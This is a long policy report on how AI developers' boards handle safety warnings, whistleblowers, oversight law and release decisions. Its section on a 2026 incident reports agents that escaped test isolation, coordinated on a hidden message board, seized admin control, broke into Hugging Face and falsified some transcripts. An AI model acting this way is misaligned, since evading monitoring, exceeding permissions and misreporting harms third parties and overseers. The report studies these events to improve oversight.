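As of August 2026, no federal law specifically protected AI employees who warn of danger, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Federal protections for private-sector workers generally depend on the kind of wrongdoing they report. For example, an employee who tells the Securities and Exchange Commission that a company has misled investors about a model's safety may be protected, but one who warns that a lawful release is reckless probably isn't.

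Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, with no threshold of 50 victims. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill and extended them to contractors. Sayidali and colleagues point out that federal employees have worked under this standard for decades without courts requiring that a catastrophe be imminent. The proposal would fix the two worst gaps in SB 53, but until Congress passes it, a developer's board that wants the broader standard would have to adopt it voluntarily.

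The European Union's AI Act also mandates whistleblower protections, as Drew notes in *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*. It applies the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive covers contractors and former staff, and in some cases, such as an imminent danger to the public, it protects people who go to the press. However, it deals with breaches of law and mainly helps people whose work falls under a member state's law, so it offers little to a researcher in San Francisco.

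### Concerns that end in resignation

Some concerns don't fit a reporting form because they are about the whole company. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and explained why in The Atlantic on October 3, 2026. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), Robinson argued that AI companies aren't being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care. He wants developers to work more like nuclear power plants and busy airports, where backup systems catch human errors, and he thinks new rules alone won't be enough. OpenAI says it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

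Robinson seems very unlikely to have reported this to a hotline. Each launch may have followed the rules, and no single report would show that the pace was too fast. But if directors had asked whoever wrote those 12 reports whether there was enough time to write them properly, they might have learned about the problem years before it appeared in The Atlantic.

Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling future AI, resigned in 2024, saying that the company was putting product development ahead of safety. The policy researcher Gretchen Krueger left OpenAI with a similar complaint, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*. More recently, Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic. He thought neither company was acting responsibly, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

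People who resign are not a representative sample of employees, since satisfied employees rarely publish essays. Axios's November 2026 report gives a somewhat broader view. It drew on more than 20 interviews with people familiar with discussions inside OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful*. Researchers and executives disagreed about how fast to develop AI and whether people could keep control of it. Some researchers were confident that people would keep control, while others wanted to pause training new models.

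Much of the worry was about models that the companies use internally and have not released. A board that hears from its advisers only before a launch could miss those concerns. Twenty interviews can't show how many employees share a view, but a board can find out by surveying its safety staff anonymously twice a year. It should also have a director, rather than the personnel department, interview every senior safety employee who leaves.

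### The October 2026 dismissals

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, at the start of October. The company said a "thorough investigation" found that they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were about "safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It told NPR that each had violated policy more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). It has not published the details.

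The researchers describe three rather different cases. In one, Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. In Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026), Korbak says that OpenAI blamed the way he had communicated with METR but gave no examples and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.

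Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, meaning that people can still follow a model's reasoning well enough to notice bad intentions. He says the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups. According to the letter from Korbak and colleagues, he had removed sensitive details before sharing material and had discussed the work with board members and senior executives.

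Wang had opened a sensitive email in an executive's account. According to the letter, she had access to the account for recruiting, had asked IT to remove that access, and reported the mistake to the executive within minutes. All three deny leaking information about OpenAI's Astra model to the press.

Their letter to the SSC, the SAG and the Mission Advisory Council asks OpenAI to keep its promise to place outside auditors within the company, preserve its ability to monitor its models, and tell employees clearly how they may work with outside safety groups. In an internal memo, an OpenAI research leader "strongly" agreed with the recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

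The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI may have good reasons that it can't publish without exposing private information or weakening its position in a lawsuit. But if Korbak's account is accurate, that doesn't explain why OpenAI refused to give him written reasons. Directors should be able to check some of the disputed facts easily. They can ask each other whether any of them knew about Balesni's work, as he claims, and the IT department should have a record of Wang's request.

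SB 53 might not help the researchers much even if their account is correct. The act doesn't explicitly protect what Korbak told METR, because METR is neither a government authority nor one of the researchers' superiors. They would have a stronger case if they had also warned their managers of a catastrophic risk and could show that the warning contributed to the dismissals.

In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety, one of two disputed dismissals there within a year. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. As Sayidali and colleagues point out, almost nobody can prove that such a dismissal was retaliation. An honest company would find it equally hard to prove that it wasn't, so OpenAI has its own reason to want someone independent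 to check.

### Concerns and secrets

OpenAI distinguishes between raising concerns and revealing trade secrets, which is reasonable in principle. Revealing an unpatched weakness could help a criminal, and revealing a new training method could help a less careful rival. Safety staff know many such secrets, and companies will give outside evaluators less access if they can't trust the employees who deal with those evaluators.

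Sometimes a safety concern is about a company secret. For example, a researcher might believe that a new model design will make the model's reasoning impossible to follow. The researcher can't explain the danger without describing the design, which may be the company's most valuable secret. Without that description, the warning sounds like a vague worry about transparency.

Confidentiality mostly stops being a problem if the warning goes to the board. Directors owe the company a duty of confidentiality and are entitled to know its secrets, so the company loses nothing when an employee gives a director the full technical explanation. Directors should reject any policy that treats a memo to a director as a leak, because it protects management from the board.

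Federal law also allows people to disclose a trade secret confidentially to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. That protection doesn't cover someone who wants to report a danger that breaks no law.

Before outside evaluators begin work, the company should list what its technical contact may share with them, name someone who can approve other disclosures the same day, and record that person's decisions. Korbak and colleagues say that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation. If so, even a careful employee could have shared something the company later decided to prohibit. Strict rules are better for employees than vague ones because employees can tell whether they are following them.

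Companies have also used contracts to keep people quiet after they leave. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That summer, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's non-disclosure agreements were illegally restrictive (Grassley, 2024). SB 53 now forbids contracts that prevent the reports it protects, but not every promise of silence. Directors should read the standard severance agreement themselves and remove any term that would stop a former employee from talking to a director or a regulator.

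### After a dismissal

A board shouldn't assume that a fired safety employee was right. Its task is to find out whether the stated reason is the real one. If it hasn't reviewed the dismissal beforehand, the safety committee should hire a lawyer who doesn't work for management and ask:

- which written rule the employee broke, and whether it existed at the time
- what happened to other people who did the same thing
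- what concerns the employee had raised, and whether anyone they had criticised took part in the decision
- whether the employee saw the evidence and had a chance to answer it

The second question is often the most revealing. If twenty people had shared similar material with evaluators and the company fired only the one who had objected to a launch, the policy violation was real but probably wasn't the reason for the firing. If the company had fired a sales manager for the same thing a year earlier, its explanation is much more convincing.

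The committee should hear from the employee directly and finish within a few weeks, while reinstatement is still realistic. Any director who had worked with the employee on the disputed matter should give evidence rather than judge the case. When the review is over, the committee should tell staff which rule was involved and whether it agreed with the dismissal, so that they are less likely to rely on rumours. It can do this without publishing private details.

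On the day of the dismissal, the committee should ask for a list of the employee's unresolved concerns and assign each one to a named person outside the chain of command that fired the employee. If a concern involves a model that is about to launch, the committee should hear it before the release goes ahead.

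## What a board must do once it has been warned

A director who hears a safety warning can act on it, or look into it and conclude that the risk is acceptable. The business judgment rule protects an informed and sincere director in both cases, but not one who ignores the warning, because a court then has no decision to defer to. Delaware courts judge that inaction under the oversight duty, which requires directors to set up a system for reporting serious risks and to act on the warnings it brings.

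### From Caremark to McDonald's

Lawyers usually call this the Caremark duty, after a health care company whose employees had paid doctors in ways that broke federal rules on patient referrals. The payments cost Caremark about $250 million, and stockholders sued the directors for failing to notice them. Chancellor William Allen thought the claim was weak, and in 1996 he approved a settlement in which the directors paid nothing. But he also wrote in his opinion that directors must try in good faith to make sure a reporting system exists. An older precedent had let them assume all was well until something made them suspicious.

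Delaware's Supreme Court adopted the duty in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) and described two ways to breach it. Directors can fail to set up any reporting system, or they can have one and consciously ignore it. In both cases they must have known they weren't doing their job. That makes the breach one of loyalty, so a charter clause can't excuse them from paying damages. The directors in *Stone* won. Their bank, AmSouth, had paid $50 million in penalties because its staff failed to report suspicious transactions, but its compliance officers reported regularly to the board, and the court would not infer bad faith just because the system had failed.

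Stockholders had little success with such claims until *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). The company in that case, Blue Bell, made only ice cream, and in 2015 a listeria outbreak traced to its products killed three people. Tests had repeatedly found listeria in its plants, and managers knew. According to the complaint, the directors didn't, because the board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss the subject and no rule requiring managers to tell it about bad results. Blue Bell answered that it had followed food regulations and that managers briefed the board on operations. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed, holding that directors must make a good-faith effort to monitor whatever is "mission critical" to the company.

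An AI developer that sells little except models is in much the same position as Blue Bell. Alphabet could argue that it isn't, since it also runs a search engine and a video site, but that argument weakens as it puts its models into those products.

The Clovis case, also from 2019, was about warnings that did reach the board. Clovis Oncology had no drugs on the market and one promising lung cancer treatment. Under the trial's rules, the company could count a tumour's shrinkage only after a second scan confirmed it. Management included unconfirmed cases in the results it published, which made the drug look about twice as effective as it was. The directors had received reports showing the discrepancy, and several had the expertise to understand it. The Court of Chancery let the claim that they had ignored the warning proceed. The same could happen at an AI developer if directors read one set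 of evaluation results in their board papers and a better set in the launch announcement.

Boeing's directors faced both kinds of claim after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. No board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and the audit committee concentrated on financial risk. The board received no regular safety reports and had no channel for employees' safety complaints. The directors did not hold a call about the first crash until nearly four weeks later, and attendance was optional. In 2021 the Court of Chancery let the case continue, treating the first crash as a warning that the board had failed to act on before the second. The directors' insurers paid $237.5 million to settle the case, and Boeing agreed to appoint a director with safety experience and an ombudsperson for employees.

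In *McDonald's* (2023) the court held that officers have an oversight duty too. Stockholders had accused the company's head of human resources of ignoring widespread sexual harassment. An officer's duty normally covers only their own area, which for a chief executive is the whole company, and it includes passing serious warnings upward. A few weeks later the court dismissed the claims against McDonald's directors because, once they learned of the harassment, they had hired consultants, changed policies and supported new training. The case against the officer then ended as well, since a board that isn't compromised decides whether the company should sue.

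### Why stockholders usually lose

Allen called the oversight claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff, and it still is. The rulings on Blue Bell, Clovis and Boeing decided only that the lawsuits could continue. At that stage a judge assumes the stockholders' allegations are true, so none of the three rulings established what the directors had done.

Stockholders bring these claims on the company's behalf, in a derivative suit. They usually have to show at the outset, with specific facts, that at least half the board couldn't judge the claim fairly. They can't question witnesses at that stage, so they rely on documents they get by inspecting the company's books. Since Delaware changed its inspection law in 2025, they can generally expect to get board papers and minutes but not directors' emails.

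Directors can oversee a risk poorly and still avoid liability. In 2020, hackers placed malicious code in SolarWinds software that reached as many as 18,000 customers. Stockholders sued, alleging that the full board hadn't discussed cybersecurity in the two years before the attack was discovered. The Court of Chancery dismissed the case in 2022. Two committees had been responsible for cybersecurity and one had received a briefing on it, and the court held that weak reporting between a committee and the board was not bad faith. It also noted that the directors hadn't let the company break the law. Delaware's judges have been very reluctant to hold directors liable for failing to monitor a business risk that is dangerous but legal.

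California's SB 53 increases the legal risk for directors of Delaware companies. An AI developer that skips its own safety tests may now be breaking state law, whereas before the act took effect it might only have been reckless. Directors who know about it and do nothing are now much closer to the conduct that courts punish.

Courts treat a bad decision differently from a failure to monitor. For example, two boards might release the same harmful model. The first reads its advisers' report, asks why three tests failed, accepts an explanation that turns out to be wrong and votes to go ahead. The second never asks for a report. The harm to the public is the same, but only the second board's directors face a serious oversight claim. This may seem unfair to the people harmed, but courts reason that directors who had to pay for every honest mistake would take no risks or would refuse to serve.

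### Habits that meet the duty

A board could probably satisfy the law with a safety committee that meets occasionally and keeps minutes. Finding out about a problem in time takes more effort, and the cases also suggest what would help.

Safety should be on the agenda of every regular board meeting, even when no release is due. The safety advisers should present it themselves, from their own unedited report.

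The board should then log every warning with an owner, a deadline and the evidence needed to close it. For example, an entry could read "The head of security will show by June 10 that monitoring covers every cyber evaluation" rather than "Management will improve monitoring", which can stay open forever. The board can start its next meeting with whatever is overdue.

Minutes should show what the directors asked and what answers they got. A useful entry might record that a director asked whether any agent had left its test environment since the last meeting, that the head of security knew of two cases, and that the committee asked for a written account within a week. Some lawyers prefer a bare "discussion ensued" because they think detail gives plaintiffs something to quote. But at Blue Bell and Boeing the thin records hurt the directors, because the courts inferred that a subject missing from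 the minutes had probably not come up.

The board also needs rules on which incidents reach directors between meetings. Without them, an engineer on call at 3 a.m. has to guess what a director would want to know. A reasonable set might look like this:

| Event | When directors hear | Who tells them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A model enters an outside system without permission, or harms anyone outside the company | The same day | The head of security calls the chair of the safety committee |
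| A model gets out of its test environment | Within 24 hours, and before the test restarts | The head of security and the safety advisers, in writing |
| Staff find signs of an escape but let the test continue | Within 24 hours | Whoever made the decision, with reasons |
| Failed attempts and false alarms | Monthly, as a count with the trend | The safety advisers |

Legal deadlines set an outer limit. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it is material. Directors who first learn of an incident from a draft filing have no time left to influence the response.

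Staff should be free to stop a runaway test without asking anybody, because part-time directors can't contain one and shouldn't try. The board should step in at the restart, when the pressure to get back on schedule is greatest and someone has to ask whether the company understands what went wrong.

### What OpenAI's staff knew, May to July 2026

The Hugging Face break-in shows how a warning can get lost before it reaches the board. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, communicated on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Two of the three investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report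 of August 26 and its shorter companion, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date | What staff found | What OpenAI did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Unclear, but the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the board |
| June 27 | A security alert led responders to a cybersecurity evaluation whose agents were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
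| July 5 | After an internal service crashed, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it | Took the service offline, revoked the agents' access and rebuilt it |
| July 7 | No new finding | Restarted the cybersecurity evaluations |
| July 11–13 | Nothing, while agents broke into Hugging Face | Nothing |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced a security incident | Contacted Hugging Face, as a customer, about its own data |
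| July 19–20 | A new alert led staff to their own agents, and then to the Hugging Face break-in | Told Hugging Face and stopped the evaluation |
| July 21 | The investigation continued | Announced its involvement publicly |
| July 25 | The investigation continued | Stopped all training and use of the research model mainly responsible |

OpenAI's staff found the message board twice before the break-in, first a team in May and then responders in June. The leaders handling the July 5 incident needed to know what both groups knew. They treated the problem as a security fault, repaired it and restarted the tests two days later. By July 8 the agents had a new message board and were back on the internet. OpenAI's account doesn't suggest that anyone hid the earlier sightings. It seems more likely that nobody had a duty to pass them on, and that each group saw an oddity in its own area.

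Executives had also heard a more general warning months earlier, in the two employees' emails about poor monitoring. OpenAI later acknowledged that the system it uses to check models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour had not been running on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that the version it has since installed would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. If that is right, the two employees had identified the most important gap.

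In a similar incident earlier in the year, OpenAI agents took over a German wiki. Nolan (2026) reported in September that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters had revealed it, although some employees had known for weeks. Not For Private Gain quotes an OpenAI employee as saying that "related incidents have been happening for a while". According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI has told the Attorney General that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A board doesn't need to be alerted to every such incident, but a monthly count would have shown that they were becoming routine.

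Under the reporting rules suggested above, the safety committee would have heard about the agents' internet access in late May, about the decision to continue the run by June 28, and about the July 5 compromise before the restart. Directors would then have had all three reports, which apparently none of the people deciding on July 7 had. The break-in might still have happened, because directors might have accepted the same reassurance that the incident leaders did.

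### What the directors knew

The public record doesn't show when OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) first heard about any of this. On July 24, Fortune (2026) quoted a spokesperson as saying that the company was reviewing the incident "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee". OpenAI's (2026) July 21 announcement of the break-in contains nearly the same words, but the company has updated the page, so they may have been added later. Neither statement covers the weeks before the break-in. In September, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to disclose how it had kept the committee informed.

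OpenAI's technical report doesn't settle the question. It describes teams reporting regularly to "executive leadership" once the response began, but covers the committee's role only in general terms. Wijk and colleagues couldn't have settled it either, because OpenAI limited the period they could examine to June 26 through July 13, which leaves out the sightings in May, and OpenAI's investigation process was outside their scope.

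One plausible reason the committee might not have known is that its best-documented work is reviewing models before release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May that it had twice formally requested a delay. The research model behind most of the attack was never meant for release, so a launch review would not have brought it to the committee. The committee can make little use of its authority over model development if it receives reports only when there is a launch to approve.

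### Facts that would and would not show a breach

Marcus (2026), a longtime critic of the AI industry, argued in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* that the board should be liable if it does nothing about the company's management. That is a defensible moral judgment on a passive board, but whether a Delaware court would hold the board liable depends on documents that nobody outside OpenAI has seen.

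The emails to executives, the June 27 advice and the July 7 restart don't prove that directors knew. The advice and the restart could both be honest mistakes by employees. An oversight claim would also probably fail if the committee had received a report on July 6, asked whether the agents could get out again and believed a wrong answer. Showing that better monitoring was possible, or that the warning signs look obvious afterwards, isn't enough to prove the claim.

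Stockholders would struggle to show that OpenAI had no reporting system at all, because the company has a safety committee with real powers and an internal advisory group. They would have to argue instead that the system covered releases but not testing, much as Boeing's audit committee covered finance but not aircraft safety. Minutes showing that the committee never discussed the containment of unreleased models would support that argument. The SolarWinds decision would favour the directors, because a system with gaps still counts as an attempt to create one.

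The directors would be in much more trouble if their June papers mentioned agents reaching the internet and the minutes recorded no question or follow-up. It would be worse still if they had told management not to send them such reports, or had let the tests restart because a launch was close. Allowing the restart for that reason would also conflict with OpenAI's mission-only clause.

Because OpenAI has two boards, a report to the SSC's chair isn't automatically a report to the PBC's board. But most of the committee's members have also sat on that board, and a court would be unlikely to accept that a director who learned something on the committee didn't know it when acting on the board.

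The executives who received the two employees' emails may be more exposed than the directors. Under *McDonald's*, an officer responsible for testing or security must deal with a serious warning in that area or report it upward. Stockholders could argue that the executives knowingly ignored a danger, because their reported reply put the release schedule first. The executives could respond that they considered the warning and judged the risk to be small, which is poor judgment rather than bad faith. That defense would be much weaker if they had known that the missing monitoring broke a law or OpenAI's published framework.

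From July 21 at the latest, no OpenAI director could plausibly claim not to know that the company's agents could escape from a test. A court would consider that knowledge when judging any later escape, as one did with Boeing's second crash. The company's response so far would help the directors if they can show that they oversaw it. OpenAI brought in outside investigators and, as Fortune (2026) reported in August, paused training for two weeks. It expected its new safeguards to increase the computing needed for parts of its training by an average of 20%. Experts told Fortune that the computing for the investigation alone had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, which is almost certainly more than it would have cost to stop one evaluation in June.

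OpenAI now also expects on-call teams to pause the activity behind a serious alert if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A new protocol will define which behaviour staff must escalate and who may approve a restart. These changes fix much of what went wrong on June 27 and July 7. But the published outline of the protocol doesn't cover when directors must hear about an incident, and the committee should add that itself.

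The committee should also commission its own inquiry, run by an independent lawyer, into the decisions, because *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) and the two August reports mostly explain what the agents did. The investigators need to find out who heard about the May sightings, what the on-call staff knew when they let the June run continue, who approved the July 7 restart and what happened to the two employees' emails. They should check important records against an independent source, because Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated.

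## Deciding whether to release, delay or stop

The oversight duty requires directors to respond to a warning but does not specify how. Most releases do not need a board decision. When one does, usually because the safety advisers object and the chief executive wants to go ahead, the directors may have only a few days to decide. They will use that time better if they agreed on a procedure before anyone knew which model it would apply to.

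### The question and the deadline

The directors should vote on a question specific enough to act on, such as "Should the company release this version of the coding model to all paying customers on October 14, with the safeguards in the advisers' report?" Asking "Is this model safe?" will lead to a long discussion and no answer, because no model is completely safe. The question they vote on should name the version, because developers keep changing a model until launch and test results for an earlier version may not hold for the final one. It should also name the customers, because a model that is too dangerous for the general public may be acceptable for fifty banks.

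The chair should then ask where the deadline comes from. If a contract imposes a penalty for late delivery, the directors can find out how large it is. A conference or a rumour about a rival's launch is a much weaker reason to hurry. OpenAI confirmed the day before its annual developer conference that it was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, although Jackson expected the timing to hurt.

A disputed release should stay on hold if the board can't decide in time. Otherwise an executive can force the release by prolonging the discussion until the deadline.

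### Separate hearings and conflicted directors

The advisers should speak to the directors first, without the executives. They may soften their objection in front of their boss, and directors who have already heard the launch plan tend to treat a warning as an obstacle to it. The executives should then make their case without the advisers. Finally, both groups should come back together to answer each other, because each side knows things the other doesn't. An executive may know that a bug in the test produced the most alarming result, or an adviser may know that the engineers already tried the proposed fix and it failed.

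Before the directors discuss what they have heard, each should write down a provisional vote and the fact most likely to change it. This takes five minutes and makes it harder for the most senior person to settle the matter by speaking first.

Directors who would personally gain from the release should not vote on it, which could exclude many of them. Not For Private Gain counted ten directors on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026, before Paul Christiano joined, and found that six had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Bret Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. Adam D'Angelo runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major customer. David Vélez and Robin Vince lead financial companies that buy OpenAI's products. Adebayo Ogunlesi's firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres, and Sam Altman has invested in some of OpenAI's partners and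 suppliers.

All six also sat on the company's board, which then had nine members. If they all withdrew, the remaining three would normally be too few for a quorum. A board in that position should set up a committee of unconflicted directors in advance, as MPower's board did.

Excluding all six from every decision would be excessive. A bank that buys chatbots for its staff gains almost nothing from getting a new coding model a month early, whereas a company that builds its products on the model might gain a lot. The board's lawyer can ask each director whether their company, investments or pay would change noticeably if the launch moved to the next quarter. Those who say yes often know the customers best, so they can answer questions and then leave before the others deliberate. The chief executive, who has usually proposed the release, should do the same.

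### Challenger and the burden of proof

On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. Rubber O-rings sealed the rockets' joints against hot gas. The forecast overnight temperature was well below freezing, and the engineers feared that cold rubber would be too stiff to seal a joint in time. They wanted to wait until the temperature reached 53°F, the lowest at which the seals had flown, and even on that flight hot gas had got past some of them.

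NASA's managers replied that the evidence was inconclusive, because gas had also leaked on one of the warmest flights. One asked whether Thiokol expected him to wait until April to launch. Thiokol's managers left the call to confer, and two engineers argued again that it was too cold to launch. A senior executive then told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers voted to recommend the launch, and the engineers had no vote. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people aboard.

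The presidential commission on the Challenger accident found that NASA had reversed the usual burden of proof. A contractor normally had to show that a launch was safe, but the night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers had to show that it was unsafe. They couldn't, because the seals had never flown at such a low temperature. Under the usual rule, the same lack of data would have stopped the launch.

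The engineers also had stronger evidence than they presented. The discussion that night covered only the flights with damaged seals, and among those the effect of temperature was hard to see. When the commission included every flight, it found damage on all four launches at 63°F or below and on only three of the 20 warmer ones. Directors should therefore ask for the tests a model passed as well as those it failed. For example, six failures might look random on their own, but the full results could show that all six came from the eight tests in which the model had internet access.

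The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who spent years studying the decision, argued that NASA and Thiokol had gradually come to accept damaged seals as normal because the joint had held each time. She rejected the popular view that managers knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to a schedule. An AI developer whose agents keep escaping from tests, as OpenAI's did, could likewise come to accept escapes as normal, because each one that causes no serious harm can make the next seem less alarming.

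An AI developer that puts the burden of proof on the people who want to release a model must choose a standard they can meet, because nobody can prove that a model is harmless. Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance initiative at Oxford, pointed out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that testing cannot reveal everything a model might do in a new situation. A workable standard might allow the model to exceed its permissions at most twice in 2,000 varied tasks, provided that the monitoring system catches it both times. The board or its safety committee should approve this limit before anyone sees the results, because people who know that the model exceeded its permissions four times will find reasons to accept four.

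The burden of proof can vary between releases. For a small update to a familiar model, it is reasonable to expect an objector to show what is wrong. The people who want to proceed should bear the burden when the model may have a new dangerous ability, or when the company couldn't undo the release.

OpenAI followed this approach with Astra in August 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not "rule out" that the model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI had come to this conclusion only the night before, and it paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules. It confirmed the rating 25 days later. If it had required its evaluators to prove the danger first, that work could have continued under the old rules for most of August. OpenAI has since added an alignment evaluation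 that a model like Astra must pass before the company uses it internally.

### Choices between release and refusal

Besides approving or rejecting a model, a board can limit its release to a few selected customers. According to MacRumors (2026), Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos in April 2026, giving access only to certain companies, including Apple, because the model could exploit the security flaws it found as well as report them. A limited release works well when the main danger is misuse, because the developer can choose users it trusts, and they can repair their own software before criminals get a similar tool. It helps less when the danger is that the model will exceed its instructions, which can happen at a reputable company too.

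Another option is a release with conditions, in which everyone gets the model but the developer disables or monitors some of its abilities. OpenAI used both approaches for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations would get the model first and most paying customers within days, while the strongest cybersecurity abilities would stay with a small group of testers. OpenAI also monitors the model's reasoning and actions and stops tasks that look unauthorised. It warned customers that this would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. A condition like this has a commercial cost, so the board should specify who may relax it. Otherwise a product manager might later do so in response to complaints.

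A delay gives the company time to fix a particular problem. In July 2025 Altman postponed, for the second time that summer, a model that anyone would be able to download and run. He said that, once released, the model "can't be pulled back", according to The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*. OpenAI cannot monitor or disable a downloaded copy, so it had to do all its checking before the release. The delay had no end date, but OpenAI released the model in early August, less than four weeks later.

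The board can also halt a release, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI abandoned that version but, according to Jackson, planned to use the same base model for later versions while it looked for ways to correct the faults.

None of these options deals with a model that causes harm before its release, so a board may also have to consider stopping training. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for customers. In this stage of training, a model learns from scores on its own attempts. OpenAI also held back its largest planned run until August 28. The company admitted "great cost and delays to frontier research". *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) described this as the first time OpenAI had paused any part of its development over safety.

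The second pause came in late September. OpenAI announced it hours after disclosing that it was reviewing several incidents in which its agents had exceeded their instructions on federal websites, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). Four weeks later, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (Reuters, 2026) reported that training had restarted with tighter security and no internet access.

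### Who made these decisions

| Decision | Who decided | What is not public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's downloadable model, delayed in July 2025 | Altman announced it | Whether any directors took part |
| Two OpenAI models, delayed before May 2026 | The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) formally requested both delays | Which models, when, why and for how long |
| Claude Mythos, limited release in April 2026 | Probably the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who normally decide; the trustees reportedly gave advice | Whether the board voted |
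| OpenAI's training pauses, summer and September 2026 | OpenAI named nobody | Whether the SSC requested or approved them |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, shelved in September 2026 | Probably Altman or a delegate, who decides under OpenAI's framework | What the Safety Advisory Group recommended, and whether the SSC was involved |

The committee's two requests for a delay are the only clear evidence in this record of directors holding back a model. In November 2025 its chair, Zico Kolter, said in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) that the committee could request a delay until the company had taken certain precautions, but he declined to say whether it had ever done so because its proceedings were confidential. The two requests became public only because Kolter had to testify in Musk v. Altman in May 2026.

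Kolter also testified that the committee had met no pushback. This may be because OpenAI's executives respect the committee, or because it asked only for delays of a few days on minor models. Outsiders can't tell which without knowing how long the delays were and what they cost.

The other decisions show that developers sometimes give up revenue for safety, but they reveal little about boards. Barez welcomed the halt of GPT-6.1 and asked for a way to find out how companies make such decisions. OpenAI could meet much of that request by stating, in one sentence of each announcement, who made the decision and whether the SSC had reviewed it.

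### What an eight-week delay is worth

Rough arithmetic can help directors see what they disagree about. In an invented example, the advisers want eight more weeks to work on a model, and the delay would cost the company $800 million. They estimate a 2% chance of a serious incident if the company releases the model now, and 0.5% if it waits. An incident would cause $100 billion of harm. The company would bear $10 billion in lawsuits, fines and lost customers, and outsiders would bear the other $90 billion.

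The delay cuts the chance of an incident by 1.5 percentage points. To find the expected saving, the directors multiply that reduction by the harm:

- For the company, 1.5% of $10 billion is $150 million.
- For society as a whole, including the company, 1.5% of $100 billion is $1.5 billion.

The delay would therefore cost the company $800 million and save it $150 million, but society would gain $700 million overall. The directors could agree on all these figures and still disagree about the release, because the decision depends on whose losses their mandate lets them count.

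The delay can't pay for itself if the board counts only the company's losses. The work would have to cut the risk by eight percentage points to save the company $800 million, and the risk was only 2% to begin with. If the board counts everyone's losses, a cut of 0.8 points is enough. The board then needs to judge whether eight weeks of work would reduce the risk by more than that, and it can do so without settling whether the current risk is 2% or 3%.

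Now suppose the work would cut the risk only from 1% to 0.8%. Society's expected saving falls to $200 million, much less than the cost of the delay, so even a board that counts everyone's losses should release the model. Advisers tend to concentrate on how dangerous a model is, but directors also need to know how the extra weeks would be used and how much that would reduce the risk.

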